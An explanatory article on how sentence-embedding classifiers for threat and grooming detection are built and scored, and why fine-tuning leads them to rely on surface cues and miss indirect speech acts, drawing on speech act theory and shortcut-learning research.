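# Why fine-tuned sentence-embedding classifiers learn surface cues and miss indirect speech acts

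## How a sentence-embedding classifier is built and scored

A sentence-embedding classifier sorts short texts into categories. A neural network called a sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers known as a sentence embedding. The classifier then uses the embedding to assign a label such as "threat" or "not a threat". Moderators and researchers use these classifiers to look for hate speech, threats and sexual grooming in more text than people could read.

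These classifiers often score well on tests but still miss harm expressed indirectly. Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, trained one on chats with online predators and found that it made its largest errors on the highest-risk passages, many of which contained nothing explicit. They attributed these errors to the model's tendency to learn surface associations. Whether they are right depends on how the classifier turns text into a label.

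"I'm going to burn down your shop" is an open threat. "Nice shop. It would be a shame if something happened to it" is literally a compliment and an expression of regret, but from the right person it is just as much a threat. Linguists call the second kind of message an indirect speech act, because the speaker does one thing with words that literally do another. A surface cue is a feature of the wording that a program can detect without working out what the speaker is doing. The word "burn" is a surface cue in the first message, but the second message has no such word.

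### From text to label

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed list. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a list of 30,000 tokens for its encoder, on which much of the later work builds. Common words are usually single tokens. The tokenizer splits a word that is not on the list into smaller pieces that are, so "lower" might become "low" and "er".

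Each token starts as a vector from a lookup table. In the smaller version of BERT, these vectors then pass through twelve layers, and in every layer each token's vector takes in information from all the other tokens, to its left and to its right. The output is one vector of 768 numbers per token. Because these numbers depend on the surrounding tokens, "shame" in "it would be a shame if" gets a different vector from "shame" in "shame on you". *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), shows this for "die", whose vectors fall into separate clusters for the verb and for the singular of "dice". An encoder of this type therefore captures more than which words occur.

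The network's behaviour depends on about 110 million adjustable numbers, called weights, whose starting values come from pretraining. Devlin and colleagues took 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the weights to make the network better at predicting the original tokens from the rest. This required no human labels, and nothing in the procedure was specific to threats.

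The encoder produces one vector per token, but a classifier takes one vector per text. Pooling combines the token vectors into one. The usual method is to take their mean, *u* = (*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ)/*n*, where *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the vectors of the text's *n* tokens. Other methods keep the largest value in each of the 768 positions, or keep only the vector of a special marker that the tokenizer puts at the start of every text.

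The final layer, called the output layer, multiplies the pooled vector by a small table of weights to get one score per label. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For two labels, the table holds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with the encoder's 110 million. The output layer has to classify the shop message using only the 768 numbers in the pooled vector, because it has no access to the words.

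### Training the encoder on pairs

Without fine-tuning, BERT is a poor sentence encoder. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared the cosine similarity of its sentence vectors with human ratings of how similar the sentences are. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Over seven datasets, its rank correlation with the human ratings, multiplied by 100, averaged 54.8 for mean pooling and 29.2 for the start marker. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind that gives each word the same vector in every context, reached 61.3.

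Their remedy was further training on pairs of sentences. Two copies of BERT with identical weights each take one sentence, and pooling gives two embeddings, *u* and *v*. The training data were about a million pairs from two collections in which annotators had marked whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. ("I'm confused" entails "Not all of it is very clear to me.") A temporary output layer predicts the annotators' label from the two embeddings and the position-by-position difference between them:

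softmax(*W*(*u*, *v*, |*u* − *v*|))

Adding the difference term raised the correlation on a development set from 66.0 to 80.8. The term makes distance useful for predicting the label, so training pulls similar sentences together and pushes dissimilar ones apart. After training, the temporary layer is discarded and the encoder is kept. The average on the seven datasets rose to 74.9.

Reimers and Gurevych also describe two variants for other kinds of data. Where people have rated similarity on a scale, training brings the cosine of each pair towards its rating. Where the data come in threes, an anchor sentence *a* with a related sentence *p* and an unrelated one *n*, training minimises

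max(‖*a* − *p*‖ − ‖*a* − *n*‖ + 1, 0),

which reaches zero once the related sentence is closer to the anchor by at least 1.

In every version, the training pairs determine what counts as "similar", and they mostly reward agreement in literal content. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of current encoders in *Position*, including the larger ones adapted from chatbot-style language models.

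### Fine-tuning the encoder or freezing it

To turn a pretrained network into a threat detector, someone still has to collect messages, label them, and train the network on them. This further training on labelled examples of one task is called fine-tuning.

For each example, the program computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. When the labels are categories, the standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the classifier gives an actual threat a 0.9 probability of being a threat, the loss is 0.11; if it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. When the label is a graded score, the usual loss is squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the true value. Bihani and colleagues scored each stretch of three chat messages by adding up 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of twelve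 grooming strategies, put a single linear layer on Sentence-BERT, and minimised the mean squared error.

Minimising the loss means shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, then repeating with the next examples. Another chapter of the same textbook, *Logistic Regression*, works through one such step for a toy sentiment classifier with two inputs, the number of positive words and the number of negative words. The example is a favourable review with three positive words and two negative ones. All weights start at zero. After one step, the weight is 0.15 on positive words and 0.10 on negative words, so both now count towards the label "positive review". The weight on negative words rose only because they appeared in a favourable review, and only further examples, in which they appear in bad reviews, can lower it.

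The developer chooses how much of the encoder to adjust. Devlin and colleagues updated every weight in the network. Jurafsky and Martin report that small changes, often to only the last few layers, tend to be enough for reasonable results. The developer can also freeze the encoder and train only the output layer on its fixed embeddings. Researchers call this setup a linear probe when they use it to find out what an embedding contains.

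*Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) points out that the field long judged encoders mainly after full fine-tuning, which measures what a network can learn with more training. Testing a frozen encoder instead measures what information a simple layer can read from it without further training of the encoder.

Fine-tuning the encoder sometimes scores much higher than training a classifier on frozen embeddings. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) reports 69.9 for a linear probe and 86.1 for full fine-tuning on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. The gap was much smaller for sorting news by topic, 84.1 against 88.2. The large sentiment gap may not apply to frozen encoders in general, since Reimers and Gurevych got 89.0 on film-review sentiment from the same source with frozen Sentence-BERT embeddings. Results also depend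 on the encoder and the number of labels. With few labels, fine-tuning may not help. *Signals and Queries* (2026) had 20 examples for each policy to be matched, and fine-tuning a small sentence encoder on them did no better than training a simple layer on the frozen one.

### What the scores measure

Take a test set of 1,000 messages, 100 of them threats. A classifier flags 80 messages, and 60 of those really are threats.

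| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are threats | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Recall | Share of threats that the classifier flags | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 for threats |
| Macro-averaged F1 | Plain average of the F1 of each class | (0.67 + 0.97)/2 = 0.82 |
| Mean squared error | Average squared gap between predicted and true scores | True 0, 1, 4; predicted 0, 1, 1; error (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3 |

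Accuracy, the share of all messages labeled correctly, is 94% here even though the classifier missed 40 of 100 threats. *Logistic Regression* gives a more extreme example, in which 100 of a million tweets are about a company's pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but has a recall of zero. F1 avoids this problem because it is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-averaging keeps a large, easy class from outweighing a small one.

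But none of these measures shows which threats the classifier missed. Suppose 60 of the 100 threats were open and 40 were veiled. A classifier that caught every open threat and no veiled ones would have the recall in the table, 0.60. On a test set with 95 open threats and 5 veiled ones, the same classifier's recall would rise to 0.95, because recall depends on the mix of threats in the test set.

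This is why it matters where the test data come from. An in-domain score uses held-out examples from the same dataset as the training data, such as messages from the same forum labelled by the same annotators. A cross-dataset score uses examples from a different dataset. Reimers and Gurevych ran a milder version of the cross-dataset test on pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. With all three topics in the training data, Sentence-BERT's rank correlation with human similarity ratings was 74.1. When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, it fell to 50.7. The correlation for ordinary BERT, which processes both sentences together and can compare them word by word, fell less, from 74.8 to 57.2. Encoding each sentence as a separate vector seems to hurt performance more when the topic is unfamiliar.

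A lower score on a second dataset doesn't prove that a classifier was relying on surface cues, because the two teams of annotators may have defined "threat" differently. It also helps to know whether anyone used labelled examples from the second dataset for tuning, which *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a guide to running such experiments, recommends reporting.

### Three possible causes of a miss

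Suppose the classifier flags "I'm going to burn down your shop" but misses "Nice shop. It would be a shame if something happened to it." The error could have arisen in any of three places, and each needs a different fix.

The input may not contain the information needed to classify a message. The second message could come from a neighbour after a storm warning, or from a man who came round last week asking for protection money. The words are identical, so a classifier that sees only the words can't separate the two cases. The sign of this problem is that people disagree about the bare text but agree once they see who is writing and what came before. Human readers are a better test of this than a larger network, which would have no more information if given the same twelve words. The three-message window in the grooming study limits the available context in this way.

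Alternatively, the information may be missing from the embedding. In this case, people can recognise the threat from the text alone, but the encoder and pooling step have not carried the information they use into the 768 numbers. One test is to train a probe, a new set of output layers, on the frozen embeddings with plenty of labelled veiled threats. If the probe does no better than a lexical baseline, a simple classifier that uses only which words occur, that suggests the information is missing. Sun and colleagues made similar comparisons for several kinds of implicit meaning and found that BERT-type encoders beat the baseline only by small margins. A probe can also fail because it had too few examples or because the information is in a form that a linear layer can't extract. Trying more labels and a more flexible output layer helps rule out these explanations.

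The remaining possibility is that the embeddings contain the information but the classifier doesn't use it. In that case, a probe trained on veiled threats can find them in the same embeddings that the classifier labels harmless. BERT's start-marker vector shows that one method can miss information that another can use. Reimers and Gurevych found that it performed worst of everything they tested by cosine similarity, yet a logistic regression on the same vector averaged 84.7% accuracy over seven classification tasks, ahead of averaged GloVe vectors at 81.5%. They explain that cosine similarity treats all 768 dimensions alike, while a trained layer can give more weight to the few that matter. The whole evaluation in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) compares how well a probe can decode sentiment from eleven frozen encoders with how well the distances between their embeddings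 reflect it.

For a fine-tuned classifier, the probe has to be run on both the original encoder and the fine-tuned one. If the probe can detect veiled threats in both, the output layer isn't using that information. If it can detect them only in the original, fine-tuning has removed the information, and a new output layer alone won't restore it.

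## What an indirect speech act is

Before training a probe on veiled threats, someone has to decide which messages are veiled threats, and they often can't tell from the words alone. In lectures published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin separated the act of saying something from what a speaker does in saying it. He called uttering a meaningful sentence a locutionary act. He called what the speaker does in saying it, such as promising, asking or threatening, an illocutionary act, or speech act for short. Acts that depend on how the hearer reacts, such as frightening someone, he called perlocutionary. "I'm going to burn down your shop" can be a threat even if the shopkeeper laughs and isn't frightened.

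A speaker can use the same sentence to perform different speech acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction, a command or a threat. Bach and Harnish, in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts* (1979), give "I'm going to pay you back for that", which might be a promise or a threat. Someone who knows English but nothing about the situation can understand both sentences without knowing which speech act the speaker is performing.

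### How a question becomes a request

Searle (1979), in *Indirect speech acts*, first published in 1975, discussed cases in which a speaker means the literal sentence and also means something more. For example, a speaker who says "I want you to do it" states a wish and, by stating it, also makes a request. Searle called the request the primary act, because it is the speaker's main purpose, and the statement the secondary act. The names are a little confusing, since the hearer has to understand the secondary act to get to the primary one.

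The conditions for making a request link the two acts. On Searle's account, a request concerns a future act by the hearer. The hearer has to be able to do it, the speaker has to want it done, and the utterance has to count as an attempt to get the hearer to do it. Speakers often make a request by asking about one of these conditions or by stating that it holds. They may ask about the hearer's ability ("Can you pass the salt?") or the future act ("Are you going to put out the garbage?"), or state their own wish ("I want you to move over"). They can also state a reason for the act, as when a passenger on a crowded subway tells someone, "You're standing on my foot."

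Searle reconstructed the hearer's reasoning about the salt in ten steps. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. The speaker has asked whether I am able to pass the salt.
2. I assume that the speaker is cooperating in the conversation, so the question has some point.
3. Nothing about this dinner suggests an interest in my abilities for their own sake, and the speaker probably knows that I can do it.
4. So the utterance is probably more than a question.
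5. Nobody can properly request something of me unless I am able to do it, and answering "yes" would confirm that I am.
6. People at dinner often want salt, and they pass it to one another.
7. I can see no other likely purpose, so the speaker is probably requesting the salt.

The words supply only the first step. The others depend on the dinner setting and on what the hearer knows about conversations and requests. Searle didn't think diners consciously go through these steps, and wrote that the hearer simply hears a request. The steps set out what would justify that interpretation.

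Threats seem to work in much the same way. A threat is credible only if the speaker can carry it out, and "I know where you live" states one thing that would help the speaker do so. A friend offering a lift home can use the same words to mean that no directions are needed.

### The hearer's inference

The assumption of cooperation in step 2 comes from H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which proposed that people expect each other to contribute what the conversation's purpose requires at that point. More specific maxims fall under this principle: speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a speaker seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for a further thought that would make the remark cooperative. Grice called such a thought an implicature.

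In Grice's example, A asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank. B replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison looks irrelevant unless B thinks the friend might be tempted to steal. B knows that A can work this out and does nothing to prevent it, so B has implicated that the friend may be dishonest.

According to Grice, the hearer makes this inference using the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, other background knowledge, and the assumption that speaker and hearer share all of this. A sentence encoder receives the words, and pretraining may have given it some of the general knowledge. It has no information about who is talking to whom unless the input includes it.

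Implicatures are hard to label for two reasons. First, speakers can cancel them. "Nice shop. It would be a shame if something happened to it, so do get that wiring looked at" contains every word of the threat but, in most settings, is no longer a threat. Second, implicatures can be indefinite, because several explanations may fit the same remark. B's comment about prison might mean that the friend is dishonest, or that his colleagues are treacherous and could get him into trouble. Two careful annotators could write down different but defensible implied meanings.

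Bach and Harnish made this inference part of a general theory of communication. In their view, hearers infer what a speaker is doing even when the speaker is literal and direct, and an indirect act takes more inference. The hearer identifies the literal act, decides that it can't be all the speaker is doing, and looks for a further act recognisably connected to it. At each stage, the hearer relies on beliefs that both people share and assume they share.

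In one of their examples, a man who has been working in the hot sun tells someone in the kitchen, "My mouth is parched." Nobody asked about his mouth, so the remark would be irrelevant if he meant it only as information. Both people know that a dry mouth means thirst and that a drink relieves it, so the most obvious interpretation is that he is also asking for a drink.

The same reasoning separates the two readings of the shop message. If the man who wanted protection money sends it, he and the owner both know that he gains from the owner's fear, so the message must be more than a compliment, and the most obvious further act is a threat. Concern about the storm fully explains the same message from the neighbour, so the owner has no reason to look for a further act.

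### Bertolet's objection

In a 1994 essay, the philosopher Rod Bertolet questioned whether the second act exists. On this view, a diner who asks "Can you pass the salt?" has only asked a question. The question functions as a request without being one, much as a guest's shivering may lead someone to close a window without the guest requesting it. Bertolet accepts that a message gets across indirectly. He objects to explaining this with a second speech act, largely because the extra act may be unnecessary if the hearer's inference already explains why the salt arrives.

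*On Indirect Speech Acts and Linguistic Communication* (2009) defends the standard view by appealing to Searle's theory and to general features of communication. One of these is Grice's point that a speaker who is communicating wants the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention. By contrast, someone who pretends to be rich so that others will believe it fails if they see what the pretence is for. The diner wants the hearer to see that she is trying to get the salt, which is very close to what Searle means by a request. The shivering guest may have no such intention.

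That seems a good answer for the salt, but not everything a hearer can infer is a speech act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts* describes someone who answers "Where is C?" with "Downtown somewhere." The answer indicates that the speaker can't be more specific. If she knew the exact address, she would be misleading her questioner but not lying, so she doesn't seem to have asserted that she couldn't say more.

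For a threat classifier, the dispute matters mainly when someone writes the labelling instructions. Both sides agree about what the diner wants and how the hearer finds out. But an annotator told to label what a message literally does will mark the shop message as a compliment, and a classifier trained on that label will learn to do the same. Asking annotators to label what the sender is trying to get across avoids the problem, whichever side is right about the second act.

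### Indirectness with and without a cue in the wording

"Can you pass the salt?" and "My mouth is parched" are both indirect requests, but a program could learn to spot the first much more easily. People make requests with "Can you...?" so often that the phrase itself is good evidence of a request, and adding "please" makes the evidence stronger. "Can you please pass the salt?" works only as a request, as Bach and Harnish point out, while "Can you pass the salt?" could in principle be asking whether someone can reach it.

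Linguists disagree about where this regularity comes from. Jerrold Sadock argued that such sentences are ambiguous, with a second, imperative meaning. Searle held that they keep their literal meaning and are used as requests by convention. Bach and Harnish thought that precedent was enough. After hearing many requests in this form, people share the expectation that a speaker who uses it is generally requesting something, and they skip the intermediate steps. A reply such as "I could, but I won't" supports the view that the sentence keeps its literal meaning, because the reply answers the literal question.

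Under all three explanations, a classifier could learn that "can you" followed by an everyday action usually means a request. It would be right most of the time without working out anything about the speaker. But it would misclassify "Can you lift your arm above your head?" as a request when a doctor asks it to find out how well a shoulder has healed.

Small changes of wording can also remove this kind of cue. "Are you able to pass the salt?" asks for practically the same information as "Can you pass the salt?", but it isn't a standard way to ask for salt. Bach and Harnish suggest that "able" draws the hearer's attention to the ability rather than the action.

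When an indirect speech act depends on context, it may contain no phrase that signals it. Bach and Harnish's examples include "The door is over there", said during an argument by someone who wants the other person to leave, and "Did you bring any tennis balls?", said by a player who is admitting to having forgotten them. They found few general rules that cover such cases. The question about tennis balls works as an admission only because both players know whose turn it was to bring them.

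Grice noticed that rewording a message usually preserves an implicature of this sort, because the implicature depends on the message's content and the situation. "Lovely place you have here. Accidents do happen" can threaten the shopkeeper just as well as the original message, though the two share almost no words. A classifier that memorised the wording of one would have little basis for recognising the threat in the other.

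The line between the two kinds moves over time. "It would be a shame if something happened to it" appears in so many gangster stories that many readers recognize it as a threat without knowing anything about the sender. With enough examples, a classifier could treat the phrase as a surface cue and might then wrongly flag "It would be a shame if something happened to spoil the picnic."

### Coded words, sarcasm and other neighbours

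Classifier studies often group indirect speech acts with other language that isn't plain, and one line of grooming research mixes them with coded vocabulary. These kinds of language differ in what a reader has to work out.

| Kind | Mild example | What the writer is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect speech act | "My mouth is parched." | Requesting a drink by stating a fact |
| Coded vocabulary | "I can't stand the weather," between colleagues whose private name for their manager is "the weather" | Complaining directly about the manager |
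| Misspelling | "You're an id10t." | Insulting someone directly |
| Euphemism | "The firm let him go." | Stating directly, in gentler words, that the firm dismissed him |
| Sarcasm | "Boy, this food is terrific!" about a terrible meal | Criticising the food by praising it |
| Implied stereotype | "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave." | Describing one man and suggesting something about Englishmen in general |

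A reader who knows what a coded word, misspelling or euphemism stands for has nothing more to infer. A glossary would be enough for "the weather", at least until the colleagues changed the code. Misspelling can be an obstacle for an encoder, because the tokenizer may break "id10t" into pieces that have little to do with "idiot", but normalising the spelling restores the ordinary insult. Neither a glossary nor normalised spelling would help with "My mouth is parched", because every word is in the dictionary and has its usual sense.

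Sarcasm is closer to an indirect speech act, because the reader has to notice that the literal statement doesn't fit the situation, which takes some of the same knowledge as understanding an indirect request. Searle still kept irony separate, because an ironic speaker doesn't mean the literal sentence, while a speaker who requests something by saying "I want you to do it" does. The two can occur together. In Bach and Harnish's example, a mother tells her son, "I'm sure the cat likes having its tail pulled." She means that the cat dislikes it, and by conveying this she asks him to stop.

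Grice used his remark about the brave Englishman to show that some implicatures come from the meaning of a particular word. By saying "therefore", the speaker commits to the idea that bravery follows from being English, without strictly saying so. The speaker is still making an assertion, and the implied part is an extra belief. Testing whether a classifier recovers implied beliefs therefore only partly tests whether it recognises requests or threats.

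Covert manipulation differs from all of these because it fails if the other person recognizes its purpose, as in the case of the man pretending to be rich. Someone who makes a veiled threat wants the victim to understand it, but an adult grooming a child might ask "Are your parents home tonight?" hoping the child will take it as small talk. The child's calm reply is therefore poor evidence that the question was innocent. A hidden attempt to find out whether a child is alone isn't an indirect speech act in the strict sense, though a moderator may have to reason about it in a similar way.

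### The limit for a classifier that sees only the text

Suppose people send the message "I know where you live" 1,000 times, with identical spelling and punctuation, and 300 of the senders mean it as a threat. The classifier receives only the text, so it computes the same embedding and gives the same label every time. Labeling every message "not a threat" produces 300 errors and labeling every message "threat" produces 700, so the classifier must make at least 300 errors.

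Random guessing doesn't help. Let *p* be the share of uses that are threats and *q* the probability that the classifier flags the message. It errs when it fails to flag a threat or flags a harmless use, so its expected error rate is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*.

The error rate changes linearly with *q*, so its minimum is either *p*, at *q* = 0, or 1 − *p*, at *q* = 1. No classifier can have an error rate on this message below the smaller of these two values. For a stream of messages, the lowest possible error rate, called the Bayes error, is the average of these limits, weighted by how often each text occurs.

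A larger network or a better embedding can't get below the limit, and more training can only bring the classifier's estimate closer to *p*. An estimate of exactly 0.3 gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.61 on these 1,000 messages, the lowest of any fixed estimate.

The derivation assumes that each use has a correct label, which depends on what the sender was doing, and that the classifier's output depends only on the text. The value of *p* also has to be right for the messages the classifier will be used on. Among messages that recipients have reported to the police, "I know where you live" is probably a threat much more than 30% of the time. Most longer messages occur only once, so *p* can't be found by counting their uses. For these, *p* is the probability that a sender who writes exactly those words is making a threat.

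A test set can hide this limit. If annotators also see only the text, they may label all 1,000 copies "not a threat". A classifier that does the same then scores 100%, although it has missed 300 threats. Measuring the limit requires labels from people who know the circumstances in which each message was sent.

The limit gives equal weight to missed threats and false alarms, which a moderator may not accept. If a missed threat is five times as bad as a false alarm, labelling every copy harmless gives a weighted error total of 5 × 300 = 1,500, while flagging every copy gives 700. Flagging every copy is then the better policy, with a recall of 1 on this message but a precision of only 0.30.

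Extra context can lower the minimum number of errors if it helps separate the uses. Suppose the classifier's input also shows whether the two people have been quarrelling. Of the 1,000 messages, 400 come from quarrels, and 280 of those are threats. The other 600 include 20 threats. The best rule is now to flag every message from a quarrel. This gives 120 false alarms and 20 missed threats, so the minimum falls from 300 errors to 140.

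But context can be informative without lowering the minimum number of errors. Suppose half of the messages arrive in the evening, when 200 of 500 are threats, and half in the morning, when 100 of 500 are. A threat is more likely in the evening, but "not a threat" is still the best answer at both times and still produces 300 errors. Context reduces the number of errors only if it makes "threat" the better answer for some of the uses and "not a threat" the better answer for others. Experiments that add earlier messages to the input can show how often real conversations provide such context.

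Some indirect messages have a low limit. If 95% of the people who send the exact words of the shop message mean them as a threat, a text-only classifier's error rate on that message could be as low as 5%. A classifier that labels the message harmless is wrong 95% of the time, and lack of context can't be the reason. Either the embedding lacks the information that human readers use, or the classifier isn't using it.

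## When fine-tuning relies on a surface cue

A classifier may fail to use information in its embeddings because an easier cue already fits the training data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training messages are threats, and 95 of those threats contain a violent word such as "burn", as do 5 harmless messages. A program that flags every message with a violent word makes 5 false alarms and misses 5 threats, so it classifies 99% of the messages correctly. It would miss every veiled threat that doesn't contain a violent word.

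That rule is a shortcut, meaning a decision rule based on a surface cue that fits the training data but fails on examples where the cue doesn't match the label. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, use much the same definition. The word "burn" is not itself a shortcut, since it is real evidence of a threat in these data and a sensible classifier would give it some weight. The problem arises when the classifier gives the word so much weight that the rest of the message hardly affects the label.

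In-domain scores don't reveal a shortcut if the cue predicts the label in the test data as it did in training. Cross-dataset scores can miss it too. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found the same types of shortcut in different question-answering datasets, so a model can rely on one and still do well on both. A more direct test uses texts that contain the cue but have a different label. *UNMASK* (2026) checks whether text classifiers predict the label associated with the cue more often on these texts than on texts without the cue. This detects false alarms, but it doesn't measure how often a classifier misses harmful texts that lack the cue.

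### The word-overlap puzzle

A well-known shortcut comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen reported that a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer" because every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This word-overlap rule usually gave the right answer on the training data, where 90% of the pairs with such overlap had the label "entailment".

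In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a BERT model that scored 84.2% on ordinary MNLI pairs. It scored 52.2%, barely better than guessing between two labels, on HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs that McCoy and colleagues built to defeat the rule. The drop is probably larger than usual, because Du and colleagues put a recurrent network on top of BERT and noted that models with a simple output layer do better on HANS.

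This is puzzling because BERT's embeddings contain the information needed to avoid the error. Probes can recover who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy, and a classifier that used this information would detect that the lawyer and the judge had swapped roles. The remaining 10% of the overlapping pairs should also have pushed the classifier towards using this information. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) set out to explain why fine-tuning would favour the weaker feature when both are available.

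### Four kinds of example

Their framework describes each text with two yes-or-no features. The target feature *t* determines the label. The spurious feature *s* often occurs together with *t* in the training data but doesn't determine the label. For a threat detector, *t* would be "the sender is making a threat" and *s* might be "the message contains a violent word". The two features give four kinds of example:

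| Kind | Message | Correct label | Result of looking only for violent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | "I'm going to burn down your shop." | Threat | Correct |
| Neither | "What time does your shop open?" | Not a threat | Correct |
| Cue-only | "The fire brigade will burn down the old barn for practice." | Not a threat | False alarm |
| Act-only | "Nice shop. It would be a shame if something happened to it," from a man who wants protection money | Threat | Miss |

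In these terms, false alarms on harmless uses of a violent word are cue-only errors, and missed indirect threats are act-only errors.

If every training example contains both the cue and the act, or neither, nothing in the data separates the two. Examples with only the cue show that the cue isn't enough. Lovering and colleagues call the share of these examples in the training set the s-only rate, here the cue-only rate, and treat it as the evidence against the shortcut.

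Even with cue-only examples in the training data, a classifier can still learn another bad rule, which is to flag a message only if it is a threat and also contains a violent word. This rule gets every "both", "neither" and cue-only example right but misses every veiled threat. Act-only examples are the only ones that contradict it, which is one reason to add them to the training data. Lovering and colleagues assumed that the training data contain no act-only examples.

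Real data can be less helpful than that, because annotators who saw only the text may have labelled some veiled threats as harmless. The framework also doesn't cover messages like "I know where you live", because it assumes that the text determines the label.

### Measuring how easily a feature can be extracted

Lovering and colleagues proposed that whether fine-tuning relies on a surface cue depends on the cue-only rate and on extractability, which is how easily a feature can be read from a pretrained representation. Probe accuracy is a crude measure of extractability because two probes might both reach 95%, one after ten examples and the other after ten thousand.

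A measure called minimum description length, or MDL, takes both accuracy and effort into account. Imagine sending someone a list of labels when that person already has the texts. You send the labels in blocks. After each block, you both train the same classifier on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. That is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1. The total is

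MDL = *n*₁ + Σ −log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*, all earlier blocks),

where *n*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, which cost 1 bit each because there is no trained classifier yet, and the sum covers every later label *y* and its text *x*. If the classifier picks up the feature after a few examples, most labels cost almost nothing and the MDL is low.

The ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) compares how hard the two features are to extract. When it is above 1, the target is easier to extract than the cue. Lovering and colleagues predicted that the lower the ratio, the more cue-only examples a model would need before it stopped relying on the cue.

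Their probes updated every weight in the network, unlike a linear probe on frozen embeddings, so MDL here measures how quickly the whole network can learn a feature from its starting point. A feature could be present in the embeddings and still have a high MDL.

### A test with number sequences

Lovering and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, where they could control both features exactly. Each example was a sequence of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The cue was always the presence of the number 2. They tried four targets, listed here with shortened examples:

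| Target feature | Example | MDL of the target (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.29 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 5 5 11 12 2 | 176 |
| It has a repeated number somewhere | 11 12 3 3 2 | 242 |
| Its first and last numbers match | 7 2 11 12 7 | 398 |

The cue's MDL was about 400 bits, so "contains a 1" was slightly easier to extract than the cue, and the other targets were hundreds of times harder. The largest values aren't meaningful as exact quantities. Sending 200,000 labels without a classifier takes 200,000 bits, so an MDL of 398,000 means classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and did worse than a coin toss. The order of the four targets still shows which were harder to learn.

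The training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. Lovering and colleagues then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them with cue-only sequences, trained a small recurrent network on each version, and tested it on 1,000 examples of each of the four kinds.

With the easy target, a cue-only rate of 0.1%, or 200 sequences, was enough to bring the error to zero. The network had learned to use the 1 and ignore the 2. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the network didn't learn to use it even when a large share of the training data was cue-only.

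The test also included sequences with the target but without the cue, the equivalent of veiled threats. The networks with hard targets eventually classified sequences with both features correctly, but not sequences with the target alone. They could detect the target when the cue was also present, as they would if they were following a rule that required both.

These networks had no pretraining, so "extractable" in this experiment just means easy to learn from scratch. The experiment shows that a neural network can rely on an easy cue instead of a hard target, but it isn't evidence about how BERT would classify a threat.

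### Twenty datasets for language models

The second set of experiments used the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa (a later model of the same type), GPT-2 and T5. For comparison, Lovering and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on GloVe word vectors. The task was to classify sentences generated by a set of simple grammars as grammatical or ungrammatical.

The targets were three kinds of grammatical rule. One was agreement between subject and verb, and another was that words like "ever" need a suitable context. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't. Both contain a negation word, so a model that relies only on the presence of "no" or "not" will accept the second sentence. Other cues included sentence length, verb tense and whether the nouns were singular. Combining the grammatical rules with different cues and sentence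 templates gave 20 datasets.

Each training set started with 2,000 examples, half with both features and half with neither. The cue-only rates were the same as before. For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest cue-only rate at which the model's F1 exceeded 0.99. They then compared these rates with relative extractability, MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*).

As predicted, the models needed fewer cue-only examples when the target was easier to extract relative to the cue. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In most cases, the relative extractability of the two features predicted the result better than the extractability of either one alone. When the target was easier to extract than the cue, the models used the target even with no cue-only examples in training.

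All four pretrained models eventually learned all 20 tasks, while the GloVe network learned only 11. In pilot tests, models that used only which words occurred couldn't solve the tasks at all. The pretrained models could therefore learn the grammatical rules, and when they failed at a low cue-only rate, the cue was the reason.

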